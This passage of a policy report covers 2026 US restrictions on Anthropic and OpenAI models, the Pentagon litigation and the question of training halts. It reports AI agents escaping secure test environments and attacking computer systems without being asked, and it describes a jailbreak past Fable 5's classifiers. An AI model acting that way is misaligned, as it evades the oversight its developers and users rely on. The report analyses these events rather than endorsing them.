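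Evidence on innovation is more mixed. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares patent applications in technologies covered by American restrictions with applications in other technologies. American applications in China fell by 12% to 40% relative to those in the other technologies. Chinese companies' applications abroad seem to have fallen too. But companies apply for patents where they expect to do business, so fewer applications in China don't necessarily mean that American companies invented less.

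Two other studies suggest that the controls did not seriously harm innovation. A 2024 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found no negative effect across thirty firms, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). The sample is small, but the result fits Crosignani and colleagues' finding that suppliers didn't significantly cut investment. CEPA, another Washington think tank, describes a study linking American controls between 2007 and 2019 to more high-quality innovation by Chinese technology firms. If that is correct, the controls pushed some Chinese companies to develop substitutes, much as Huawei did.

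### The comparison that would isolate secrecy

These studies measure the effects of restrictions, not of secrecy. They compare restricted companies or technologies with unrestricted ones, without separating cases where the government explained its decision from cases where it didn't. The studies of the public lists also leave out the most secret restrictions, which are is-informed letters that nobody has disclosed.

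To measure how secrecy affects firms' responses, researchers would need two groups of firms facing the same restriction, penalties, and publicity. The government would show its evidence to only one group. Researchers could then compare how many firms in each group sued, moved operations abroad, redesigned their products, or stopped more business than the order required. No government is likely to run this experiment, but existing cases might allow a rough version.

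On 30 October 2018, BIS added the Chinese chipmaker Fujian Jinhua to the Entity List, describing it in general terms as a threat to national security. Two days later, prosecutors published an indictment that accused it of stealing trade secrets from Micron. BIS listed other companies without any such detailed public accusation. Jinhua's suppliers could see what it had allegedly done and judge whether their other customers were similar. If secrecy causes overcompliance, they should therefore have dropped fewer unlisted Chinese customers than the suppliers of those other companies did.

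However, prosecutors choose which cases to publish and probably publish the strongest ones, so any difference might reflect the quality of the evidence rather than its disclosure. In December 2024, Congress required unclassified reasons for every listing on the Pentagon's section 1260H list, so comparing how companies responded before and after that change might be more useful. Researchers would still have to account for the department avoiding listings it couldn't justify in public, and for any changes in how much a listing harms a company.

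## How Anthropic and OpenAI responded to restrictions in 2026

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter restricting its AI models, probably under the same power it had used for years to send private licence letters to chip companies. Anthropic, which was already suing the Pentagon over a different restriction, negotiated its way out of this one. Two weeks after the letter, the White House asked Anthropic's rival OpenAI to hold back a new model, and OpenAI reluctantly agreed. All of these measures limited who could use finished models, and none halted training.

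### The order of 12 June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted organisations, which used it to find and fix software security flaws.

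Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. In a statement that day, Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a possible "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards.

Bloomberg, not the government, published the letter. Duncan (2026) reports in the Washington Post article *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* that the department cited its power to control exports of technology that could reach a foreign military or spy agency. Just Security called the order unprecedented in breadth because it applied to every non-American in the world.

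Anthropic shut both models off for everybody. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company explained that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The shutdown went further than the order required, but Anthropic had few alternatives. Serving only American companies would not have been enough, because many of their engineers and security staff are foreign nationals. Anthropic could perhaps have kept serving a few customers who could vouch for every user, but arranging this would have taken time.

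The shutdown also showed every customer what they lost because of the order, much as TikTok's brief blackout had done. This helped Anthropic, though the company may not have intended it. Within two days, more than a hundred technology and security executives had asked the government to lift the ban.

Anthropic knew a good deal about the technical claim, even though the letter contained little detail. By the time of its statement, it had reviewed a demonstration of the technique and read a report that it believed was behind the order, which it later said was correct. But without written reasons, it couldn't be sure that answering the claim would end the restriction.

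### Two accounts of the government's reason

The better documented account begins with Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service. Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the concern to the White House.

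Anthropic tested whether other models could reproduce the finding. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far weaker than Fable. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Amazon and the government both had the report and could have repeated the tests.

The other account, from the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026), is that officials acted after suspicions arose that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos 5. The article gives no source or details for this, and neither of Anthropic's statements mentions it.

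Suspicions about China would explain some features of the order that the Amazon report doesn't. A flaw in Fable's safeguards is a poor reason to restrict Mythos, which had fewer safeguards by design and went only to selected users. Barring foreigners is also an odd remedy for a jailbreak, since an American criminal could use the technique too. Officials had worried about foreign access to Mythos before. According to Duncan, they had recently considered export controls because Anthropic had given a South Korean telecoms company access to the model, and they held off when Anthropic revoked the access.

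However, the government lifted the controls after Anthropic dealt with the reported bypass, which suggests that the bypass mattered. Officials may have used an export control simply because it was the fastest power they had. Both accounts could be true, and the public record doesn't show how much weight officials gave each.

People also disagree about whether Anthropic had a chance to prevent the order. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said that officials had asked the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to resolve the jailbreak, and that they acted "reluctantly" after he was uncooperative. Politico reported that Amodei argued in three phone calls that the finding was not a real jailbreak. If Sacks is right, Anthropic was able to make its case before the order, but it disputed the problem when officials wanted a fix. A source close to the company told the Washington Examiner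 that its staff had met officials online every day since first hearing of the concern.

### Protest, compliance and repair

Anthropic said in a single statement that it would comply with the order and that it disagreed with it. It argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially stop all new releases of advanced models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law, with fair procedures and a technical basis. It called the order "a misunderstanding", which left officials room to change their minds without admitting bad faith.

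Anthropic had examined the claim and thought the order was very unlikely to be well founded, so p in the earlier model of willing compliance was close to zero. It still obeyed within hours. The penalties for illegal exports were presumably enough on their own to make it comply, as they had been for the chip-design companies.

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington in the week after the order and worked through the report with officials and Amazon. It then trained a new classifier to block the behaviour Amazon had described. The company says the classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless coding and debugging work more often. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong.

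The company had thus blocked what it considered routine defensive work. That was sensible if it got two flagship models back, but it makes the new classifier weak evidence that the original danger was serious.

On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

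Anthropic published four commitments at the same time. It would give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. It would provide staff and computing power for joint research, and it would work towards a voluntary security standard for the industry. The company presented these as extensions of nearly two years of cooperation.

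*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) cites a letter seen by Reuters in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep these commitments.

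This is effectively a mitigation agreement. Anthropic reached one in less than three weeks, while TikTok negotiated for years and failed to get one. Unlike TikTok's ownership, the reported gap in Fable 5's safeguards was a problem that engineers could fix and government testers could check.

Anthropic does not appear to have sued over the June order. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), updated on 14 October, describes two lawsuits by the company, both about the Pentagon.

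### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI faced its own restriction while Anthropic's models were still offline. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports that two White House offices asked the company to give GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. According to Axios, the government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. A source said officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

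OpenAI agreed, and the limited preview began on 26 June. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) explain in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the company shared customers' names with the government, which gave feedback on them. OpenAI said it was taking a "short-term step" because this was the strongest path to wider availability within weeks.

OpenAI objected mildly. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the process was "not our preferred long term model", and the company said publicly that it shouldn't become the default. OpenAI's own tests gave it some grounds for complaint. Sol, the most capable version, had found the beginnings of an attack on two web browsers but had not produced a working one, so it stayed below the "critical" level in the company's risk framework.

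CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The full release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

Undisclosed evidence seems to have played little part in this case. Officials were worried about what OpenAI's own model could do, and OpenAI knew more about that than they did. OpenAI lacked a published standard for when the model was safe enough to release. According to Axios, Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model, but a company can't easily plan for a test that has no written passing standard.

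### Executive Order 14409 and how voluntary it was

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after officials argued for weeks about how restrictive and how mandatory it should be. The order directed agencies to create a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before wider release. It also set up a clearinghouse for agencies to share information about software vulnerabilities.

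The process is formally voluntary. When Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* described the July release as a green light from the administration, a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted". The official pointed out that the executive order bars mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models, and said that companies alone decide when and how widely to release them.

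The framework did not yet exist when GPT-5.6 was ready, so OpenAI and the government improvised. OpenAI probably could have ignored the request without breaking any law. But two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had effectively pulled Anthropic's best models off the market with an order that applied immediately. Two days before the preview began, Altman discussed GPT-5.6 with Lutnick, whose department had issued that order. OpenAI could reasonably have expected a refusal to lead to a compulsory restriction.

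OpenAI can't have acted only out of fear of being treated like Anthropic, because it had reportedly been working with officials on the release since before the June order. It also had its own reasons to avoid a public failure of its safeguards. Still, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, seems right to call the arrangement an "informal" licensing regime. Customers needed government clearance during the preview, and critics complained that companies had no published criteria to meet and no way to appeal.

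### The Pentagon's supply-chain risk designations

Anthropic's other dispute was older and much more bitter. The Pentagon had used special versions of Claude since March 2025, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two, arguing that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law didn't yet adequately address AI surveillance.

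On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. He said that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. The threats are hard to reconcile because together they imply that the company is both dangerous and essential.

Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also ordered military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. Anthropic received a formal letter on 4 March.

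The reasons took longer to emerge. They were in a four-page memo of 2 March by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael called Anthropic a "hostile party" that could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, possibly through hidden backdoors. He complained that it wanted a say in operational decisions, that it had aired the dispute in the press, and that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. According to the company's brief (Anthropic, 2026), it received the determination, dated 3 March, only on 19 March, ten days after it had sued.

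The government later filed its entire record on the public docket, so the reasons officials had withheld from the company were unclassified and did not need to be secret. The company could have answered them if officials had shared them.

Anthropic filed two suits on 9 March because the Pentagon had used two statutes. One suit, in a federal court in California, challenged the designation under section 3252, a military procurement law, along with Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. The other challenged the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that this law lets a company go straight to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days.

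### Two courts and opposite results

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the restrictions at issue in her case on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she held that officials had retaliated against the company for its public statements, denied it due process and misused the procurement law.

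Lin concluded that the assessment in Michael's memo rested on a "core misunderstanding" of the technology, which Anthropic could have cleared up if officials had shown it the memo first. Anthropic submitted sworn evidence that it can't access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that the Pentagon tests every new version before using it. The government offered nothing to contradict this and stopped defending the claim about backdoors. Of the cases in these sections, this one shows most clearly what a government can lose by withholding a technical claim from the company that knows whether it is true.

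Lin also relied on the D.C. Circuit's due process ruling for Hesai, issued nine days earlier. She noted that on 4 March, two days after writing his memo, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. The email is hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage.

The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. It weighed a limited financial risk to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), No. 26-1049. Judge Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Rao joined it.

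The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion, but it emphasised a risk other than the backdoors. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the majority cited the limits Anthropic trains or builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked, and a disagreement over whether the contract allowed its use in an overseas operation. The judges thought officials had acted because of a contract term, not the company's opinions. They also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision.

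The two courts applied different statutes, but they also disagreed about what counts as a risk. Lin asked whether Anthropic might sabotage its own product, while the D.C. Circuit was willing to count the chance that Claude would refuse a lawful military task. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates when it reserves control over lawful uses of a critical tool. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the D.C. Circuit majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to other kinds of threat.

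Judge Henderson dissented. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* summarises her as arguing that Anthropic "did fall" within the Act's definition of a supply-chain risk. This is almost certainly an error for "did not", since the majority had upheld the designation on the ground that Anthropic met the definition.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic complains that the ruling leaves an American company with less procedural protection than "purported foreign terrorist organizations". It also accuses the Pentagon of changing its reasons, which may leave a company rebutting a reason that officials no longer rely on. After the claim about access to deployed models collapsed, government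 lawyers argued that the real worry was what Anthropic might change before delivering each new version.

On 20 November, when the court had not yet decided whether to take the case, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would. Meanwhile the Pentagon may keep removing Anthropic's products from its systems. Lin's judgment still blocks the section 3252 designation and Hegseth's order to contractors.

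### Why Anthropic sued over one restriction and negotiated over the other

| | Pentagon designations | June export order | GPT-5.6 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who lost access | The Pentagon, other agencies and military contractors | Foreign nationals, and in practice everyone | Customers outside an approved group |
| Reasons given to the company | A memo, 15 days after the formal letter | Oral evidence of a jailbreak | General concern about the model's abilities |
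| What officials wanted | An end to two limits on use | A fix and future cooperation | A slower release |
| Response | Two lawsuits | Compliance, protest and repair | Compliance and mild protest |
| Duration | Partly in force after nine months | 18 days | 13 days |

The contrast in the table is a little misleading, because Anthropic negotiated with the Pentagon too. Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language for three months. The company sued only after the talks failed and it received the designation.

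The biggest difference was probably whether a technical fix was possible. Officials could say, at least in conversation, what was wrong with Fable 5's safeguards, and engineers could change a classifier without giving up anything the company considered a principle. Changing a classifier could not resolve the Pentagon dispute, because the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop two limits that the company said were part of the reason it existed.

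Speed was also a reason to negotiate in June. Anthropic's fastest win in court, the March injunction, came 17 days after it sued. If it had sued on the day of the June order and won just as quickly, it would have got its models back on 29 June, one day before the government lifted the controls. It might well have lost, as it did when it asked the D.C. Circuit for emergency relief in the spring.

The law also provided a clearer way to challenge both Pentagon designations in court than to challenge an export control, against which Anthropic, like the chip companies, would have had to rely mainly on constitutional claims.

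Anthropic told Lin that the Pentagon restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, mostly because contractors and other customers might leave. The Congressional Research Service was more sceptical, noting that the Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, while the company's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May. The contract's value does not include the loss of other customers, and Anthropic's estimate depends on how many would have been scared off without the injunction.

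Anthropic doesn't seem to have published an estimate for the June order, which affected its newest models but left its other products on sale. The company had filed papers for a stock market listing on 1 June, so it presumably had a strong interest in ending the dispute quickly, before prospective investors began to see its best products as unreliable.

Perceived retaliation explains the Pentagon suits well, since Trump and Hegseth had insulted Anthropic in the announcements. It explains less fully why Anthropic responded differently in June. Just Security noted speculation that officials were targeting the company again, and Hegseth publicly connected the new order with his own department's break with Anthropic. Anthropic could have pleaded retaliation a second time, with Lin's injunction to support it, but it instead spoke of a misunderstanding.

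Suing one department didn't prevent Anthropic from reaching a deal with another. While its engineers were in talks over Fable 5, its lawyers filed a new petition against the Pentagon's 3 June decision to keep the designation (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). This is somewhat reassuring for a company that fears a lawsuit will damage all its other relationships with the government. But Anthropic's models were unusually useful to the government, which was already testing Mythos for cyber defence, and a less valuable supplier might have had a harder time.

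### Congress, customers and rivals

Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. They asked what analysis his department had done before imposing the controls and whether Anthropic's models differed from other AI tools. They also asked what "principled distinctions, if any" the department was drawing, so that other developers could tell whether they might face similar controls.

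Customers mostly complained about losing a defensive tool. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) quotes the executives' letter, signed by people from Adobe, Zoom and Google, among other companies. They argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said that broad nationality rules could split security teams and push people towards less transparent workarounds.

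Foreign governments' worries lasted longer. Some European lawmakers called America's power to cut off the models a "kill switch". A week before the order, the president had stated in a memorandum that no vendor should be able to stop US national security agencies from using an AI system they depend on. Just Security pointed out that the order then made Anthropic cut off allied governments in the same way.

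Anthropic's rivals behaved less predictably. Amazon's report prompted the June order, and Amazon then helped Anthropic review the evidence. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. The announcement reportedly led some users to delete ChatGPT and coincided with Claude becoming the most popular free app in Apple's US App Store. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit, but they signed in a personal capacity, so the brief is weak evidence of what their companies would risk for a competitor.

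### A quick repair, or leverage without reasons

There is a reasonable case that the June order worked. Researchers at a major company had found a real gap in the safeguards of a very capable model. By the government's account, officials asked for a fix, met resistance, and imposed a restriction that lasted until they got the fix. They may also have been sincerely alarmed, as the CIA's director compared the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons on the day the controls ended. Few other restrictions in these sections ended so soon, and Anthropic called the resolution constructive.

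The case against the ban is mostly that it was disproportionate. If Anthropic's tests are right, officials banned a model for doing something that much weaker models could also do, and left those models on sale. The government had also helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. One legal expert asked Bloomberg Government why any developer would volunteer for such testing if it might lead to a ban based on results the developer disputes.

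The terms of the settlement also give the leverage theory some support. They included promises about future models, which weren't needed to close one gap in Fable 5, and Lutnick kept the power to restore the ban. Companies could conclude that the government can extract useful concessions without a strong basis for its order, which would lower their estimate of p for the next order.

Anthropic has proposed a partial remedy, a scale for rating jailbreaks that it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft rates techniques by how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into a real attack, and how easily others could find them. Amazon's finding would presumably score low on the first criterion. Officials could publish such a rating without revealing the technique, so they could give a public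 reason for a restriction even when the details are hazardous.

A rating wouldn't help if officials issued the order mainly because of other evidence. They may have had intelligence about Chinese access to Mythos that they never described to anyone outside the government. If so, the order was better justified than it appeared, and the safeguard Anthropic spent 18 days repairing was only part of the problem.

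## What the evidence implies for halts on AI training

Anyone forecasting how developers would respond to a training halt justified by undisclosed evidence has to rely on analogies with the earlier cases and on what developers have said about slowing down.

### What developers say they would accept

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports a government power to block releases, but has argued against stopping AI development. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he compared advanced models to aircraft and proposed mandatory third-party testing for models above a computing-power threshold. The government could block a release if the tests showed unacceptable risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that accelerates the other three. He wanted protection against arbitrary decisions, and thought any organisation facing adverse government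 action should have access to AI as capable as the government's. He didn't explain what a developer could see if the evidence was classified.

In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. According to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), critics objected that the industry itself could in theory stop the work.

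Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, made a fuller case in September. He worried that AI had begun to help build its successors faster, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to. But he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Day (2026), in *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown*, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with him, and that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right".

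Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible to build.

Anthropic has a stake in how any slowdown works. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and a slowdown that binds everyone tends to protect whoever is ahead. Still, Amodei's statements suggest that Anthropic would object to a halt unless it found the evidence convincing, which is hard if officials won't disclose it.

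Public proposals for slowing AI mostly address who should check compliance. None seems to explain in detail how a developer could contest secret evidence used to justify a training halt.

### The antitrust suit

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They claim the companies illegally agreed to slow down, largely through their leaders' public statements on 12 September, the day Amodei's essay appeared. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the alleged harm is that subscriptions lost value.

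The evidence of an agreement looks thin. Three executives publicly approved of an essay whose author had written that some forms of coordination would need government support. The plaintiffs also cite the July statement, which mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman thought companies could start without one. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant an exemption.

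The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself. OpenAI did this shortly afterwards. Fortune reported on 26 September that OpenAI's agents had again escaped a secure test environment and that the company was pausing training for a second time. This is the closest thing to a training halt so far, but OpenAI knew its own reasons and could restart when it chose.

The US government has shown little interest in ordering a halt. President Trump called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy", and on 29 September six companies signed a one-page White House accord that mostly left them to police themselves. The accord vaguely mentions future "laws or regulations" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). But the same administration imposed the June order on Anthropic with no warning to customers, so its enthusiasm for AI doesn't rule out a sudden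 halt.

### When a developer can test the claim

An AI developer can often test a claim about its own model, whereas TikTok couldn't run an experiment to find out whether China would one day demand its data. Being able to test the claim may make a developer either more or less willing to obey an order to halt training.

In the earlier example, a firm that saw no evidence put the probability that the order was well founded (p) at 0.75. It complied because the expected cost of disobeying, 312.5, was higher than the cost of obeying, 300. Suppose the firm now tests its model for the alleged danger and finds nothing. Such tests find nothing 40% of the time when the danger is real and 95% of the time when it is not.

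Out of 100 orders like this one, 75 are well founded and 25 are not. The test comes back clean for 30 of the well-founded orders and 23.75 of the unfounded ones, so the firm's new estimate of p is 30/53.75, or about 0.56. The expected cost of disobeying falls to 200 + 0.56 × 150, or about 284, and the firm is no longer willing to comply.

Although the firm has reasoned correctly from these numbers, more than half of the orders it refuses after a test finds no danger are well founded. If the test finds the danger, p rises to 0.97 and the firm complies.

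A clean result from a weaker test would be less likely to stop the firm from complying. If the test missed 70% of real dangers, a clean result would lower p only to 0.69, and the firm would still comply, at 303. With these numbers, a clean result changes the decision only if the test catches at least 37% of real dangers. A developer that is honest about how weak its tests are should therefore be more willing to obey.

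In practice, tests of AI models miss things. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company, two governments and outside organisations spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Amazon's researchers still found a way past them, though Anthropic considered it minor. A halt may also concern a model that doesn't exist yet, in which case the developer can test only earlier or half-trained versions. And if the secret claim is that foreign spies have got into the company, the developer can't check it by testing the model.

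Developers also have a motive to believe a clean result. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

### What a briefing or an outside tester would change

After the clean test, the firm will comply only if p rises from 0.56 to at least 0.67. A confirmation would raise p that far if it were only 1.6 times as likely for a well-founded order as for an unfounded one.

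A confidential briefing might not meet even this low standard, because officials choose what to show. Suppose they can make a convincing presentation for 90% of well-founded orders and 60% of unfounded ones. A convincing briefing then raises p to only 0.65, and the firm still refuses, at 298 against 300. Employees with security clearance could also use a briefing to spot a technical mistake like the one in the Pentagon's memo about Anthropic, but they might be unable to tell their board or engineers what they had learned.

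An outside tester who sees both the secret evidence and the model could be far more persuasive. If the tester confirms 90% of well-founded claims and only 10% of unfounded ones, a confirmation raises p to 0.92 and the firm complies, at 338. This assumes the tester doesn't make the same mistakes as the firm. If the tester can't confirm the claim, p falls to about 0.12, so officials with a weak case have a reason to refuse outside testing. A developer could reasonably treat a refusal as a sign of a weak case unless officials had another explanation.

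Some candidates for this job already work inside AI companies. In September Anthropic committed to giving embedded evaluators from organisations such as the research group METR ongoing access much like an employee's. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks, and wrote that they had started work by November. Altman has promised similar access, and the White House accord also calls for outside evaluators.

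The government and a developer might struggle to find a tester they both trust. The government's testing centre, CAISI, belongs to the department that issued the June order, so a developer might discount its findings. Officials may also distrust an evaluator that the developer invited, much as they doubted Oracle's ability to police TikTok.

### Whether rivals stop too

How much a halt hurts a firm depends heavily on what its competitors do. The firm can go on selling its older models, so in the first weeks it might lose less revenue than Anthropic lost in June. The research it can't do is a larger loss. If AI is speeding up AI research, as Amodei believes, each month of delay may put the firm further behind its competitors.

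Suppose that 60 of the 300 in the example comes from losing ground to rivals who keep training. If every rival stops, the cost falls to 240, and the firm complies even after its clean test. It would also comply if it thought there was at least a 27% chance of them all stopping. Rivals also affect the benefit of complying. If the danger is an AI system that could attack the whole internet, a firm that halts alone is still exposed to the systems that others build.

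A private letter is a poor way to order such a halt because it binds only the company that receives it. A developer wouldn't know whether its rivals had received letters too, and after the subscribers' lawsuit its lawyers might advise against asking. A public order covering every large developer would solve this problem, even if the evidence stayed secret. Obeying such an order isn't an agreement between competitors, so it should also avoid most of the antitrust risk.

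### Suing, bargaining and lobbying

| Response | What would make it more likely | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Litigation | No law clearly authorises the halt, or the secret claim is technical | Anthropic's suit over the alleged backdoors |
| Relocation | The halt is national, and another country offers chips and power | Kaspersky's move to Zurich |
| Negotiation | Officials can say what would end the halt | Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 |
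| Lobbying | Rivals can keep training, or a change of policy looks likely | TikTok's approach to Trump |
| Partial compliance | A number defines the halt | Nvidia's H20 chip |
| Overcompliance | The limits are unclear and the penalties heavy | Synopsys's pause in Chinese sales |

An American developer would have better grounds for a lawsuit than Kaspersky, Huawei or TikTok had. Judges upheld those restrictions largely because they accepted predictions about what Russia or China might do, and officials can't exclude an American company for being foreign. But American companies can still lose, as Anthropic did when the D.C. Circuit upheld one of the Pentagon's designations of it. Officials could also cite a foreign threat by alleging that another government's spies had copied the developer's model.

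It isn't clear which existing law would authorise a training halt. Export controls restrict who receives a technology, and an American company that trains a model at home with American staff isn't obviously exporting anything. The developer might win in court, as TikTok did in 2020, if a president stretched an existing power to cover a halt, but would probably lose if Congress had authorised it.

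A lawsuit might also be too slow. The developer would need an injunction quickly, but it could struggle to prove immediate, lasting harm while its older models were still on sale. A judge who had privately read evidence of a possible catastrophe would probably be cautious about letting training resume. If the halt covered experiments, the developer might not be able to produce the technical evidence it needed to win.

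A halt on all AI training could block a negotiated settlement. Anthropic got the June order lifted by training a new classifier, which such a halt would have prohibited. A workable halt would need an exception for safety work.

Negotiation is harder when officials won't describe the danger, because the developer can offer only general concessions. Anthropic already made many of these in its June commitments, so it has fewer left to offer.

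Some bargaining over AI safety already happens in private. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the government and AI companies were working on secret safety measures, while the companies proposed ideas to keep receiving federal contracts. Officials and a developer could agree on a training halt in the same way, before the public heard of it.

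Public lobbying would be less effective than it was for TikTok. Nobody uses an unfinished model, so a developer couldn't get millions of users to call Congress about losing it. The developer could still recruit chipmakers, cloud companies and investors, who would all lose money from a halt. It could also wait for policy to change. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that Trump revoked President Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, then created a voluntary review of new models 17 months later.

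A halted developer might also lobby to have its rivals halted, since that would reduce its losses and might be easier to win than a repeal. In June, Anthropic asked for rules that apply equally to all leading developers.

### Moving training abroad

AI training is much harder to move than Kaspersky's customer files were. A developer would need a data centre with many advanced chips and enough electricity to run them, and large sites take years to build. It could rent space in an existing data centre, but the owner would often be an American cloud company or depend on American chips. That owner would face a choice like the one Apple and Google faced over TikTok, with less public support for taking the risk.

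US chip controls already depend on who uses a chip as well as where it is. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that a November 2023 rule requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to a company whose parent is headquartered in China, even if the chips go to another country. Chinese companies could still rent computing power from data centres abroad.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

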